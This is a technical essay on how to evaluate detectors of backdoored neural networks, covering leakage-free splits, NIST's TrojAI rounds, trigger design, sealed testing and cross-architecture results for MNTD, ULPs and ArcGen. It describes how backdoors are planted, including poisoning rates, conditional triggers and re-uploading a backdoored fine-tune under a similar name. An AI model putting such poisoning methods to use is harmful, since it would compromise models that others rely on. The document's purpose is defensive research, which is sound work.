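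Most public models have many relatives. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and found that 20 family trees contained half of them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models there, comparing descriptions such as licences, languages and tasks. By this measure, models from the same tree resembled each other more than random pairs did, and two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. The weights of such siblings may not follow the same pattern.

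A random split of public models would therefore put models from each large tree on both sides of the split. But a detector that worked only within the 20 largest trees would cover half of the models Horwitz's team examined, so a claim limited to known base models can be worth testing.

### Where the malware comparison fails

*TESSERACT* uses malware that attackers wrote and crawlers collected from real app markets. By contrast, evaluators build nearly all backdoored test models themselves. TrojAI's evaluators made 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The mix of attacks in such a set reflects the evaluators' choices, so a detection rate of 90% does not mean the detector would catch 90% of the backdoored models that real attackers make. Malware authors also change their programs to escape detection, whereas a held-out attack from a published paper is new to the detector but was not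 designed to defeat it.

One advantage of building the models is that the evaluator knows which ones are backdoored, whereas malware researchers have to rely on antivirus products that disagree with each other. The evaluator can also plant every attack in every architecture, and so can vary the attack or the architecture while keeping the other fixed. Malware researchers are limited to the combinations attackers have produced.

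Models are expensive to build, so a backdoor test may cover only six architectures, while Haque and colleagues had 1,380 malware families. Testing a detector on 500 models in two held-out architectures gives a precise score for those two, but little evidence of how it would perform on a third architecture.

Code that appears only in one malware family identifies a file as malware, but weights inherited from a base model don't indicate whether a model has a backdoor, as long as equal numbers of clean and backdoored models descend from that base. Training on other models from the same base still helps, because it gives the detector examples of normal weights for that base. Huster and colleagues use this directly by subtracting the reference model's weights from the suspect model's, which leaves mainly the changes made during fine-tuning.

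Dates matter less for AI models than for malware. An evaluator can train all the test models in one week, and a model released tomorrow may be an ordinary descendant of a years-old base model. A later date matters when it coincides with new architectures, training recipes or attacks, and an evaluator can often test those changes separately. A date-ordered test is still a good approximation of real use because it includes all the changes together, but it cannot show which of them caused a drop in detector performance.

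### Keeping relatives on the same side

Despite these differences, a detector's score is too high if the test models have relatives in the training set and future models won't. This is a form of leakage from test data into training, which is common well outside security research. According to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 published papers in 17 scientific fields whose results were invalid because of leakage, and their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

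*Refnd* (2026) gives an example from biology using peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that belong to families. When the peptides were split randomly into training and test sets, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.60 for one type of classifier and 0.66 for another. When related peptides were kept in the same set, the correlation was about 0.51 for both.

A closer case is *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), which looks for signs of dishonesty in a language model's internal activity. In a control test designed to contain no useful signal, the AUC was nearly 1.0 because identical or nearly identical samples were on both sides of the split. Keeping each cluster of duplicates on one side removed the leak.

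No standard correction can repair a score from a bad split, because the inflation varies by classifier. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), which tests classifiers that sort purchases into categories, duplicate items raised one classifier's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points and another's by 3.4 on the same data. The first gains more from duplicates because it copies the label of the most similar training example.

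The remedy is a grouped split:

1. Record each model's base, architecture, task, attack, recipe, code and random seed.
2. Link models that share a base. Also link clean and backdoored twins, which the evaluator trained in the same way except for the poisoned examples.
3. Treat all models connected by links, directly or through other models, as one group. Assign each group as a whole to training or to the test.
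4. Choose the features, tune the detector and set its threshold using only the training groups.

Splitting twins between training and test can distort a score in either direction. If the clean twin is in training and the backdoored one is in the test, a detector that copies the label of the most similar training model will mislabel the backdoored twin. Another detector may do unusually well because it can compare the backdoored twin with the clean one. Twins should stay on the same side of the split even when the claim concerns known base models and the evaluator deliberately puts the same base on both sides.

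The definition of a derived model in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) is a good starting point for linking models to their parents. It covers any model made by training another model's weights further, storing them at lower precision or merging them with other weights. Sharing only an architecture or code does not count. Merged models need care because they have several parents and so connect separate trees. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the Qwen 2.5-7B family, some of them merges. An evaluator can keep all the parents' trees on the same side of the train-test split or leave the merged model out.

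Public models often lack a reliable record of their ancestry. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes a way to sort models into trees from their weights alone. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a similar method for language models, but its five test trees had only seven or nine models each.

Models grouped by base can still have similarities across groups, such as shared training data. The evaluator can link models that share these too, but with too many links, every model ends up in one group and no split is possible. For example, this happens if the evaluator plants every attack in every architecture and links models that share either an attack or an architecture. The evaluator can avoid this problem by using a grid of attacks and architectures and reporting results for each kind of novelty separately.

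### A grid of 30 combinations

Suppose an evaluator has six architectures and five attacks, which gives 30 combinations, or cells. Holding out two architectures and one attack divides them as follows:

| | Four known attacks | One new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Four known architectures | 16 cells for training | 4 cells that test the new attack |
| Two new architectures | 8 cells that test new architectures | 2 cells that test both |

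The evaluator also needs a baseline from the 16 familiar cells, because a score on new architectures means little without a score on known ones. Suppose each architecture has four base models, and the evaluator makes 20 backdoored models per cell. In each familiar cell, five of the 20 models come from each base. The evaluator trains the detector on models from three of the bases and reserves the fourth for testing. In each of the four cells with the new attack, all 20 models come from the reserved base, so no test model shares a base with a training model.

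Clean models have no attack, so they belong to an architecture and not to a cell. Huster and colleagues faced this when they trained a detector on one trigger and tested it on another. They put half of the clean models on each side. Here the evaluator makes 80 clean models per architecture, 20 from each base, and assigns them along with their base:

| Models | Backdoored | Clean | Sentence that a good score would justify |
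|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 16 cells, three bases per architecture | 240 | 240 | None |
| Baseline: the same 16 cells, reserved bases | 80 | 80 | "It finds known attacks in new base models with known architectures." |
| New attack: 4 cells | 80 | The same 80 | "It finds this new attack in known architectures." |
| New architectures: 8 cells | 160 | 160 | "It finds known attacks in these two new architectures." |
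| Both new: 2 cells | 40 | The same 160 | "It finds this new attack in these two new architectures." |

The population has a total of 600 backdoored and 480 clean models. The baseline and the new-attack test use the same clean models, so any difference in AUC between them comes from the backdoored ones. The baseline already uses new base models, so a further drop in the eight cells suggests that the architecture has an effect beyond that of an unfamiliar base. The bottom row has four times as many clean models as backdoored ones, so for comparing rows, AUC, the detection rate and the false positive rate are safer than precision or F1.

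Within each row, every architecture has the same ratio of clean to backdoored models. If most ResNets were backdoored and most transformers were clean, a detector could score well just by recognising the architecture. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, found a similar problem with classifiers that predict whether a drug acts on a protein. A crude rule based only on how often each drug or protein had appeared in positive examples did about as well as the advanced methods. When they gave each drug and protein equal numbers of positive and negative test examples, the rule's performance fell almost to chance, and the advanced methods also did much worse.

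The evaluator should balance base models, tasks and training scripts in the same way. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* describes software that keeps similar samples on the same side of a split while preserving the mix of classes on each side. The software needs a measure of similarity between samples. For AI models with the same architecture, this could be the distance between their weights.

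### From the weakest claim to the strongest

The possible claims run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The detector works on new models fine-tuned from known bases, with known attacks.
2. It works on new base models with known architectures and known attacks.
3. It works on a new architecture with known attacks, or on a new attack or recipe in known architectures.
4. It works on a new attack in a new architecture.
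5. It works on new architectures, attacks and recipes in models that another team built with its own code.
6. It works on backdoored models made by real attackers.

The alternatives in the third claim are independent, so success with new architectures is not evidence of success with new attacks. A small test also gives only narrow support for a strong claim. In the grid, the two cells that combine a new architecture with a new attack both use the same attack, so success there would not show that the detector finds other new attacks.

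Biologists have used a similar scale for programs that predict whether two proteins interact. Park and Marcotte divided test pairs into those with both proteins in the training data, those with one, and those with neither. *SPRINT* compared five programs on Park and Marcotte's data, and performance fell from each group to the next. The ranking also changed, as two programs that were close to the best on familiar proteins got worse on unfamiliar ones and another overtook them. A ranking of backdoor detectors on familiar models could be just as misleading for a buyer who expects unfamiliar ones.

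The fifth claim is usually the strongest an evaluator can test, and testing it requires a second team to build some of the models. If one laboratory builds them all, its habits and scripts can leave the same traces in every cell, including those where both the architecture and the attack are new.

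## Building the test models and keeping them sealed

Testing detectors on a grid of architectures and attacks requires training models to fill it. TrojAI's evaluators built 27 datasets of models between 2020 and 2024 and recorded both their methods and their mistakes.

They split most datasets into three parts. Teams could download the training models, along with labels that identified the backdoored ones. NIST kept the test models on its own machines and ran the teams' detectors on them there. It also kept a holdout set, mainly to check whether the teams had tuned their detectors to the test set. Reese and colleagues list the sizes of all the sets, including these:

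| Round | Task of the models | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | Classifying traffic signs | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 (February 2021) | Classifying traffic signs | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| 6 (April 2021) | Judging whether a review is positive | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| 22 (August 2024) | Identifying the packer used on Windows malware | 120 | 462 | 462 |
| 26 (October 2024) | Following written instructions | 11 | 136 | None |

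About half of the models have a backdoor, so there are roughly 50 backdoored test models in Round 1 and 240 in Round 6. The programme cut the number of training models to encourage detectors that need few examples. In some later rounds it released only one clean model and one backdoored one.

### Architectures, tasks and starting weights

TrojAI began with image classifiers, partly because software can calculate how a tiny change to any pixel would alter the network's output, which helps in searching for a trigger. Text does not allow such tiny changes because it consists of separate words.

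The evaluators used the ResNet50, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 architectures in Round 1. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, they made the training images themselves by placing invented traffic signs on road scenes and varying the weather, the viewing angle and the position of the sign. This let them control where each trigger went and record its size and colour.

Models in later rounds detected objects in photographs, analysed text, steered agents through simulated worlds or sorted network traffic. The smallest had only a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to nine billion parameters. One round consisted of Android malware classifiers, which the evaluators trained on the Drebin data and then backdoored.

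The evaluators also had to choose between training each model from scratch and fine-tuning an existing one. Models trained from different random starting points end up with very different weights, but fine-tuned copies of one model stay close to it, so a detector can subtract the original's weights, as Huster and colleagues did. Reese and colleagues report that fine-tuning made detection significantly easier for weight-based methods, while trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch.

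TrojAI trained models from scratch whenever feasible, but it fine-tuned all of its language models because of the cost. Reese and colleagues describe training from scratch as the more challenging and realistic test, but whether it is more realistic depends on the attack. They also describe an attacker who downloads a public model, adds a backdoor by fine-tuning and uploads the result under a similar name. A buyer could often download the original too, so a test without the original would be harder than the buyer's real task.

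An evaluator who fine-tunes models to insert backdoors also needs to fine-tune the clean models, on harmless data and for a similar number of steps. If the clean models were untouched copies of the original, a detector could score perfectly by flagging every model whose weights had changed.

### Choosing the triggers

The trigger in Round 1 was a single-colour polygon on the traffic sign. The evaluators varied the architecture, the size of the polygon (about 6% or 20% of the sign) and the share of the target class's training images that were poisoned (about 10% or 50%). They recorded the polygon's colour and number of sides but did not control them. None of the three controlled factors was strongly related to how hard the backdoor was to detect.

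Later triggers were more selective. Some worked only on one class of sign, others only in one part of the image or in one colour. The evaluators taught a network such a condition by also training it on correctly labelled images with the trigger in the wrong setting. Otherwise the network might have learned that the polygon always meant the target class. Some models had up to four triggers, and some triggers changed the colour of the whole image, like an Instagram filter.

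A detector's score depends on the mix of triggers in the test set. In Round 11 (September 2022), the evaluators analysed 96 of the better detectors, from six teams. Accuracy on backdoored models dropped by more than 20% when the models had no filter trigger. The same detectors would have scored higher on a test set with more filter triggers.

Text triggers need an extra check because their meaning can affect even a model without a backdoor. NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021*, which describes Round 5, gives the character "^", the word "cromulent" and the sentence "I watched an 8D movie." as examples of triggers. The models in that round judged whether a review was positive or negative, so a trigger such as "what a waste of money" would push any of them towards a negative verdict. The evaluators therefore ran film reviews with and without each trigger through 100 clean models to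 make sure that the trigger did not shift the verdict by itself.

In one of the simulated worlds, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding squares of lava, and the trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a cross. That pattern can occur by chance in the game's random maps. Reese and colleagues consider such triggers more realistic than altered sensor readings, because an attacker is more likely to be able to rearrange an agent's surroundings than to tamper with its sensor signal.

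### The models that failed to qualify

A test model has to do its normal job, and a backdoored one also has to respond to its trigger. The image classifiers in Round 1 had an accuracy above 99%, and NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* reports the same for Round 3. Models in Round 5 needed only 80% accuracy, but the triggers had to work at least 95% of the time.

TrojAI left 28,235 trained models out of its published rounds, more than it included. Over half of them, 15,464, came from Round 5. According to their catalogue entry, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), some were extras, others missed the criteria for accuracy or attack success, and the models may be poorly trained. Because the total includes both extras and failures, it does not give a failure rate.

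The thresholds usefully remove models whose triggers never work, which hardly count as backdoored, and models so inaccurate that a buyer would reject them anyway. But they also remove models whose backdoors work only some of the time, which may be good enough for an attacker, and clean models of middling quality, which may cause many of a detector's false alarms in practice.

In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar filter to 288 models that find objects in images. They used mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model finds and labels objects. A backdoored model had to score above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 with the trigger present. Their detector's average accuracy of 97% was therefore measured on attacks that make the model fail almost completely when the trigger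 appears.

Thresholds can also distort the grid. If an attack rarely reaches 95% in a certain architecture, the few models that qualify may be easier or harder to detect than the rest. The evaluator should report how many models were rejected from each combination and why. Rejected models whose backdoors are confirmed to work at least some of the time can then form a separate test.

### Differences that have nothing to do with a backdoor

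A detector can separate clean from backdoored models without finding any backdoors, just as the malware classifiers tested by Chow and colleagues learned to recognise app markets.

Poor accuracy is one possible cue, but a network that keeps mistaking one class for another may have a backdoor or may simply have learned badly. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training so that an ordinary network misclassifies them, cause similar confusion. A patch that reliably changes a clean network's output looks much like a trigger.

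TrojAI's evaluators tried to reduce both problems by making all their models accurate and hard to fool. From Round 3, they used adversarial training, in which the network learns to correctly classify images that the training software has altered to provoke mistakes. This makes it harder to find a patch that fools a clean network, so a planted trigger should stand out more. The evaluators varied the strength of the alterations and applied them to either 10% or 30% of the training batches. In Round 5, they included some models without adversarial training, because they didn't know how it would affect detection in text models. Despite these efforts, the teams had to build filters to remove false positives.

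The length of training may be another cue. In Round 10 (August 2022), 70 detectors were right about 94% of the time on models trained for fewer than four epochs (passes through the training data) and about 75% of the time on the others. Longer training might make a backdoor harder to find, or clean and backdoored models might have differed in how long they trained. These averages are consistent with either explanation. The effect of a model's accuracy varied between rounds. In Round 4, backdoored models with lower accuracy were harder to classify, while in Round 11 those with higher accuracy were harder.

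The malware studies compared malicious and harmless apps from the same source and period. The equivalent for models takes several steps:

1. Train clean and backdoored models with the same script, software versions and hardware, in random order over the same weeks.
2. Put triggers into the training images of some clean models too, but leave the labels correct. A detector then gets no credit for noticing that someone edited the images.
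3. Apply the same accuracy threshold to both groups, and compare their accuracy and length of training afterwards.
4. Remove file names, dates and training logs before running the detector.
5. Train a simple classifier on the recorded details alone, such as accuracy, number of epochs and file size. If its AUC is well above 0.5, the two groups differ in ways that a detector could exploit.

Some differences between clean and backdoored models are hard to remove. Many developers use early stopping, which ends training once a model stops improving, and a backdoored model may train for longer because it has to learn a trigger as well as its normal task. Forcing both groups to train for the same time could leave them with different accuracies. The evaluator can instead pair clean and backdoored models that happened to train for similar lengths of time and check whether the detector still separates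 them.

### When the labels are wrong

Evaluators who build their own models should know which ones are backdoored, but software bugs can still make the labels wrong. In Round 1, a bug left four training models and two test models labeled as backdoored even though they had no trigger. The test set had about 50 models labeled as backdoored, so a perfect detector would have appeared to miss 4% of them.

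Round 5 had the opposite fault on a larger scale. While packaging the models, the evaluators accidentally let triggers into some that were supposed to be clean. This affected 158 models in the training set, 47 in the test set and 38 in the holdout set. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* record for the test set, half of its 504 models were backdoored, so a perfect detector scored against the original labels would have had a false positive rate of 19% (47 of 252) and an AUC of about 0.91. NIST now advises researchers to ignore Round 5 and use the similar Round 6.

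Checking the models immediately after training would not have caught this error, because it happened during packaging. The evaluator should test the final files and run the population's triggers on both the clean and backdoored models.

### Natural trojans in clean models

Natural trojans, such as a learned association between grass and cows, also complicate the labels. A model with one still counts as clean, so a detector that flags it gets a false positive, even though an attacker could exploit the weakness. Reese and colleagues conclude that some detection methods could help developers find and fix such flaws.

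A natural trojan might have arisen in two of TrojAI's cybersecurity rounds, in which models classified network traffic as harmless or as commands to hijacked computers. For the second of these, the evaluators randomised the device and network addresses in the data so that the models would not rely on them. If a model had learned that a certain address always meant harmless traffic, anyone able to forge that address could have used it as a trigger.

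The evaluator has to decide before the test whether the detector should find only planted backdoors or any small pattern that controls the output. If the target is planted backdoors, flagging a model for a natural trojan, which is such a pattern that nobody planted, is a false positive. Counting it as a success after seeing the detector's results would raise the score unfairly, unless the evaluator searched the unflagged models for natural trojans just as thoroughly.

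Reporting such cases separately is more useful. Suppose a detector flags 12 of 100 clean models and supplies a candidate trigger for each. The evaluator tries the candidates on new images, and nine of them reliably change the output. The false positive rate for planted backdoors is still 12%, but a buyer would want to know that nine of those 12 models have an exploitable weakness. A weight-based detector supplies no candidate triggers, so the evaluator would have to run a trigger search on the models it flags.

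Reese and colleagues report that many of TrojAI's false alarms were just misclassification errors, which is another reason to include clean models of ordinary quality in the test.

### Three hundred models out of 900 million

Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they could control in Round 4 allowed about 900 million different models. They had detector results for about 300 of these, or 0.00003%. Even the simpler models, such as image classifiers, took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100, a graphics card used in data centres. At that rate, training all 900 million would take one card at least half a million years.

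Testing only a tiny percentage of the possible models has little effect on the precision of an average score. If the evaluator draws 300 models at random, half of them backdoored, and the detector finds 80% of the backdoors, the margin of error on that 80% is about six percentage points either way. It would be almost the same if there were only 9,000 possible models.

The greater danger is that the detector fails in some setting and the average doesn't show it. A setting that occurs in 1% of models will appear in about three of the 300, and a combination of two such settings will probably not appear at all.

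Uneven sampling can also produce misleading results. In Round 4, the evaluators did not control how often the training images contained fog and rain, so the mix was uneven. Their analysis suggested that backdoors were harder to detect in models trained on images with less fog and rain, though they warned against relying on this. In Round 11, they controlled the amount of fog and rain and found a small effect in the opposite direction. Detectors were right 86.7% of the time on models with little fog in their training images and 83.9% of the time on the rest. The detectors and triggers had also changed, so the better balance may not fully explain the reversal.

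An evaluator with a few hundred models can still sample the possibilities sensibly:

1. Choose the few factors that the claim is about, and give each combination the same number of models. Round 1 had three architectures, two trigger sizes and two poisoning rates. This made 12 combinations, with an average of about 42 backdoored training models each.
2. For less important factors, make sure that every pair of settings occurs together. Ten factors with three settings each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, but a carefully chosen set of 27 models can include every pair of settings three times.
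3. Draw everything else at random, and record it.
4. After removing the models that miss the thresholds, compare the remaining mix with the plan and train replacements where there are gaps.

The 27 models in the second step are too few to measure a detection rate, and they can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined. Repeating the set with different base models and random seeds gives a better estimate of that rate.

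For the last step, TrojAI's evaluators used SMOTE, a method that creates artificial data points between existing ones. They applied it to lists of model settings to generate missing configurations, which they could then train as real models. This fills gaps in the range of trigger sizes, for example, but it cannot produce a kind of trigger nobody has included yet.

### Running detectors on sealed models

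TrojAI's teams never received the test models while a round was in progress. Each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file, called a container, and uploaded it. NIST's server then took over:

1. It copied the container into a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own processor cores and graphics card.
2. It disabled the internet connection, so that the detector could not send data out or fetch help.
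3. It ran the detector on the sealed models.
4. It saved the results, shut down the job and posted the score on a public leaderboard.

The evaluators withheld the test models from the teams because the programme wanted automatic detectors, and researchers with access might have examined the models by hand. The drawback was that the teams could not supervise their own code.

Research code often needs its author nearby when it runs, so sealed testing requires more reliable software. NIST provided a second server that ran each container on a few of the public training models, so that teams could find bugs without using the sealed ones. For official results, the container also had to be able to retrain the detector on a new population of similar models, so that others could later test it on models that did not exist when the team built it.

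Each score leaks a little information about a sealed test set. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, keep the changes that raised their score and drop the others, so a detector could appear to improve by luck alone. Suppose a team submits 20 detectors that each have a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average with 100 test models and about 83% with 462. Real submissions from one team tend to make the same mistakes, so the false gain is usually smaller. Limiting submissions and using a larger test set both reduce it.

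A detector could in principle also leak details of the sealed models by writing them into its log, which NIST returned to the team that had submitted the container. An evaluator can prevent this by returning only error messages and running times.

Without a sealed set, researchers may do their final tuning on the test models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues set each method's cut-off at the value that gave the highest accuracy on the test models. This treats the competing methods alike, but it makes the 97% a best case. They also tried choosing the cut-off from clean models alone, which is closer to what a buyer could do.

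NIST keeps its TrojAI test and holdout models sealed only until a round closes, and then publishes them. Anyone can now develop a detector on the published models, so a high score on an old test set is no longer evidence that the detector works on unseen models.

### Checking for overfitting with a holdout set

The holdout set is a check on the leaderboard. If a team has tuned its detector to the test models, the detector should do worse on the holdout models, on which the team got no feedback.

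NIST first made this comparison at the end of Round 1. The target was a cross-entropy below 0.3465, half of what a detector would get by giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor. Five submissions had met the target on the test set. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), three of them also met it on the holdout set, scoring 0.22, 0.23 and 0.28, and the other two missed it, scoring 0.40 and 0.41. NIST concluded that the teams "collectively haven't over-fit the test dataset".

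That conclusion is reasonable but not firm. The holdout set had only 100 models, and the 95% margins for the two failures were about 0.12 and 0.13, wide enough to include the target. NIST had also picked these submissions because they did well on the test set. Some had probably been lucky there, so they would tend to do worse on new models even if nobody had tuned anything.

For Round 4, the evaluators compared each team's scores on the training, test and holdout models across successive submissions. After a poor start, one team submitted three detectors that did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets. Its next detector did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, well enough to meet the target. Another team's last submission showed the same pattern. The earlier detectors had overfit the training models, and reducing the overfitting improved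 performance on new models. Test scores were not significantly better than holdout scores, so the evaluators found no sign that teams had used repeated submissions to extract information about the test set.

The result does not hold in every round. The evaluators found that the best detectors' cross-entropy changed between the test and holdout sets by an average of about 8% in the image rounds but 42% in Round 8, where the models answered questions about a text. The best detector on that round's test set had a cross-entropy of 0.307 there and 0.436 on the holdout set. Three other detectors that ranked among the top five individual detectors on both sets also did worse on the holdout set.

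Detectors could do worse on the holdout set than on the test set because they were overfitted to the test set, or because the holdout set happened to contain harder models. One way to tell is to run a detector that its developers finished before they saw any test scores. If it also does worse on the holdout set, the models there are probably harder. If only the repeatedly submitted detectors do worse, overfitting is the more likely cause.

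Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several detectors, held up less well. The evaluators built two kinds from the teams' submissions. In Round 8, the cross-entropy of one rose from 0.253 on the test set to 0.483 on the holdout set. The other's rose from 0.334 to 0.701, which is slightly worse than answering "50%" every time. Reese and colleagues believe the ensembles were prone to overfitting.

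Even a perfectly sealed test set may contain no new kinds of model. In Rounds 3 and 5, NIST drew the test models from "an identical generating distribution" to the training models, with the same architectures, kinds of trigger and training recipes. This is a random split with the test models kept secret. Similar scores on the test and holdout sets are evidence that the teams did not tune their detectors to the sealed models, but not that the detectors would work on an architecture absent from the training, test and holdout sets.

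## Holding out whole architectures and whole test rounds

The direct way to find out whether a detector works on new architectures is to train it on some architectures and test it on others. Yang and colleagues did this in a study of 16,896 image models. TrojAI's evaluators held out whole rounds of the competition, running detectors that teams had built for one round on the models from other rounds.

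### Two detectors that read a model's answers

Yang and colleagues designed their detector, ArcGen, to improve on two older meta-classifiers, MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns (ULPs), and compared all three. MNTD scores a model from its outputs on ten optimised images. For a network that distinguishes 43 traffic signs, those outputs total 430 numbers.

ULPs follow the same plan with a simpler classifier. They also use the suspect model's logits, the raw scores that a network computes before it converts them into probabilities. Kolouri and colleagues find the patterns *z*₁ to *z*ₘ and the classifier *h* by solving

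minimise over *z* and *h*: Σ ℓ(*h*(*f*(*z*₁), …, *f*(*z*ₘ)), *c*) + λ Σ *V*(*z*)

The first sum is over the training models, where *f*(*z*) is a model's output for a pattern, *c* is the model's true label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong classification. The second sum is over the patterns. *V* measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, so this term keeps the patterns smooth, and λ sets its weight.

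Kolouri and colleagues had already planned for new architectures. While training the patterns, they randomly switched off units in the training models so that the patterns would depend less on one network's exact structure. They then took patterns trained on networks of one fixed design and tested them on 600 VGG-like and 400 ResNet-like networks of random depth and width. The patterns still worked on the other type of architecture, "albeit with some sensitivity loss", and they advised training the patterns on the type of architecture one expects to examine.

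### The drop on three unfamiliar architectures

Yang and colleagues found a much larger loss. For each of three architectures (a simple convolutional network, SENet18 and ResNet18), they trained 256 clean and 256 backdoored models, using triggers with random patterns, sizes and transparency. They trained the detectors on these and tested them on other models, which had learned from a separate share of the images. The test models had the same three architectures or one of three new ones. These are the AUCs for traffic-sign models with a patch as the trigger, averaged over five runs:

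| Architecture | In training? | MNTD | ULPs | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Yes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| SENet18 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

MNTD averaged 0.91 on the architectures it was trained on but 0.53, barely above chance, on the others. An evaluator who had only the first three architectures and split their models at random would have missed this drop.

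The AUC of 0.32 for ULPs on EfficientNetB0 is worse than chance, so clean models usually got more suspicious scores than backdoored ones. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC to 0.68, but only someone who already knows which models are backdoored can tell that the scores need reversing.

The drop occurs because a model's outputs depend partly on its architecture. Suppose that on one query, clean ResNets give "stop sign" a probability of 0.2 and backdoored ResNets give it 0.6. A detector trained on these models learns to treat a higher probability as more suspicious. If clean EfficientNets give 0.7 and backdoored ones 0.9, the detector still ranks them correctly, although a threshold set on ResNets would flag them all. If the backdoored ones give 0.5 instead, it ranks them backwards. AUC measures only the ranking, so a new threshold could not have raised the AUC of MNTD or ULPs.

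An evaluator can't predict from accuracy which architectures a detector will perform poorly on. Yang and colleagues cite differences in accuracy as further evidence that architectures produce different outputs. But in their own figures, clean MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and SENet18 models were all about 97% accurate on traffic signs, yet MNTD's AUC was 0.57 on MobileNetV2 and close to 0.9 on the other two.

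### How ArcGen aligns the architectures

ArcGen also sends queries to the suspect model, but it is trained to ignore whatever differs between architectures. It adds four things to the basic design:

1. **Alignment layers.** The joined answers pass through two extra neural-network layers before they reach the detector. If the list has *d* numbers, the first layer expands it to 4*d* and the second reduces it to *d* again. The output is the list of features, *e*, on which the detector bases its score.
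2. **An architecture discriminator.** A separate small network tries to tell from *e* which architecture the model has. Its loss, *L*ₐᵣ꜀ₕ, is the cross-entropy of its guesses. With three architectures, a discriminator that cannot tell them apart scores ln 3, or about 1.10, while one that gives the right architecture a probability of 90% scores about 0.11. The discriminator trains to lower this loss, while the queries and alignment layers train to raise it.
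3. **Sample-level alignment.** The defender plants the same backdoor, with the same trigger and target label, in a model of each training architecture. Every five passes through the training models, an extra step pulls the features of these matching models together. It minimises the average cosine distance between them, which is 0 if two lists of features are proportional to each other and 1 if they have no direction in common.
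4. **Random weight masking.** During training, ArcGen sets a random share of each model's weights to zero, to imitate variation in architecture. Kolouri's team had the same aim when it switched off units. Neither trick can imitate a kind of layer that is absent from the training models.

The queries and alignment layers therefore minimise

*L*ₜ − λ*L*ₐᵣ꜀ₕ

where *L*ₜ is the average penalty for wrong verdicts on backdoors and λ sets how strongly the training favours features that hide the architecture. Yang and colleagues used λ = 1.

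This training could also remove evidence of a backdoor. If most of the training ResNets were backdoored and most of the SENets clean, any sign of a backdoor would help the discriminator predict the architecture, and the alignment layers would learn to suppress that sign. The equal numbers of clean and backdoored models in each architecture prevent this.

To find out which parts matter, Yang and colleagues removed them one at a time. Averaging their AUCs for patch triggers on traffic signs gives this comparison:

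| Version of ArcGen | Three training architectures | Three new architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Without sample-level alignment | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Without the discriminator loss | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Without either alignment loss | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Without weight masking | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Without alignment layers | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Either alignment loss alone gives most of the gain. With neither, the averages drop almost exactly to MNTD's, so the extra layers help only if training also aligns the architectures.

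The last row needs more caution because training failed to converge in that test. The researchers had moved the two layers into the detector, after the point where the discriminator reads the features. The failure to converge explains why ArcGen failed even on familiar architectures. It shows that ArcGen's training scheme needs the layers, but MNTD has none and still did well on the architectures it was trained on.

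Alignment can only work if backdoors leave similar traces in different architectures. Yang and colleagues tested this by training backdoored models with a penalty that tied each model's ArcGen features to its architecture. The models learned their normal task, but their attack success rate stayed near zero. The researchers take this as a sign that most backdoor features don't depend on the architecture. This is weak evidence, because they tried one penalty on three architectures, and the penalty may simply have interfered with learning the trigger.

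### The gain and what is left of the problem

ArcGen did better than the older detectors on all three of the small-image tasks. Each cell below gives the average AUC for patch triggers, first on the three training architectures and then on the three new ones:

| Images | MNTD | ULPs | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.91 → 0.53 | 0.74 → 0.49 | 0.98 → 0.80 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
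| Small colour photographs | 0.69 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.51 | 0.93 → 0.82 |

The improvement of "up to 42.5%" in the study's abstract is ArcGen's largest gain over MNTD in the main tests. It occurred on MobileNetV2 traffic-sign models whose trigger covers the whole image, where ArcGen's AUC was 0.97 and MNTD's was 0.55.

ArcGen still performed poorly on EfficientNetB0 for traffic signs, with an AUC of 0.62 for patch triggers and 0.57 for whole-image triggers. On colour photographs with patch triggers, its AUC was 0.75 for EfficientNetB0, compared with at least 0.92 for each training architecture. Yang and colleagues call the traffic-sign result an isolated case and say that ArcGen does about as well on EfficientNetB0 as on familiar architectures in the other two tasks, which is too generous for the colour photographs.

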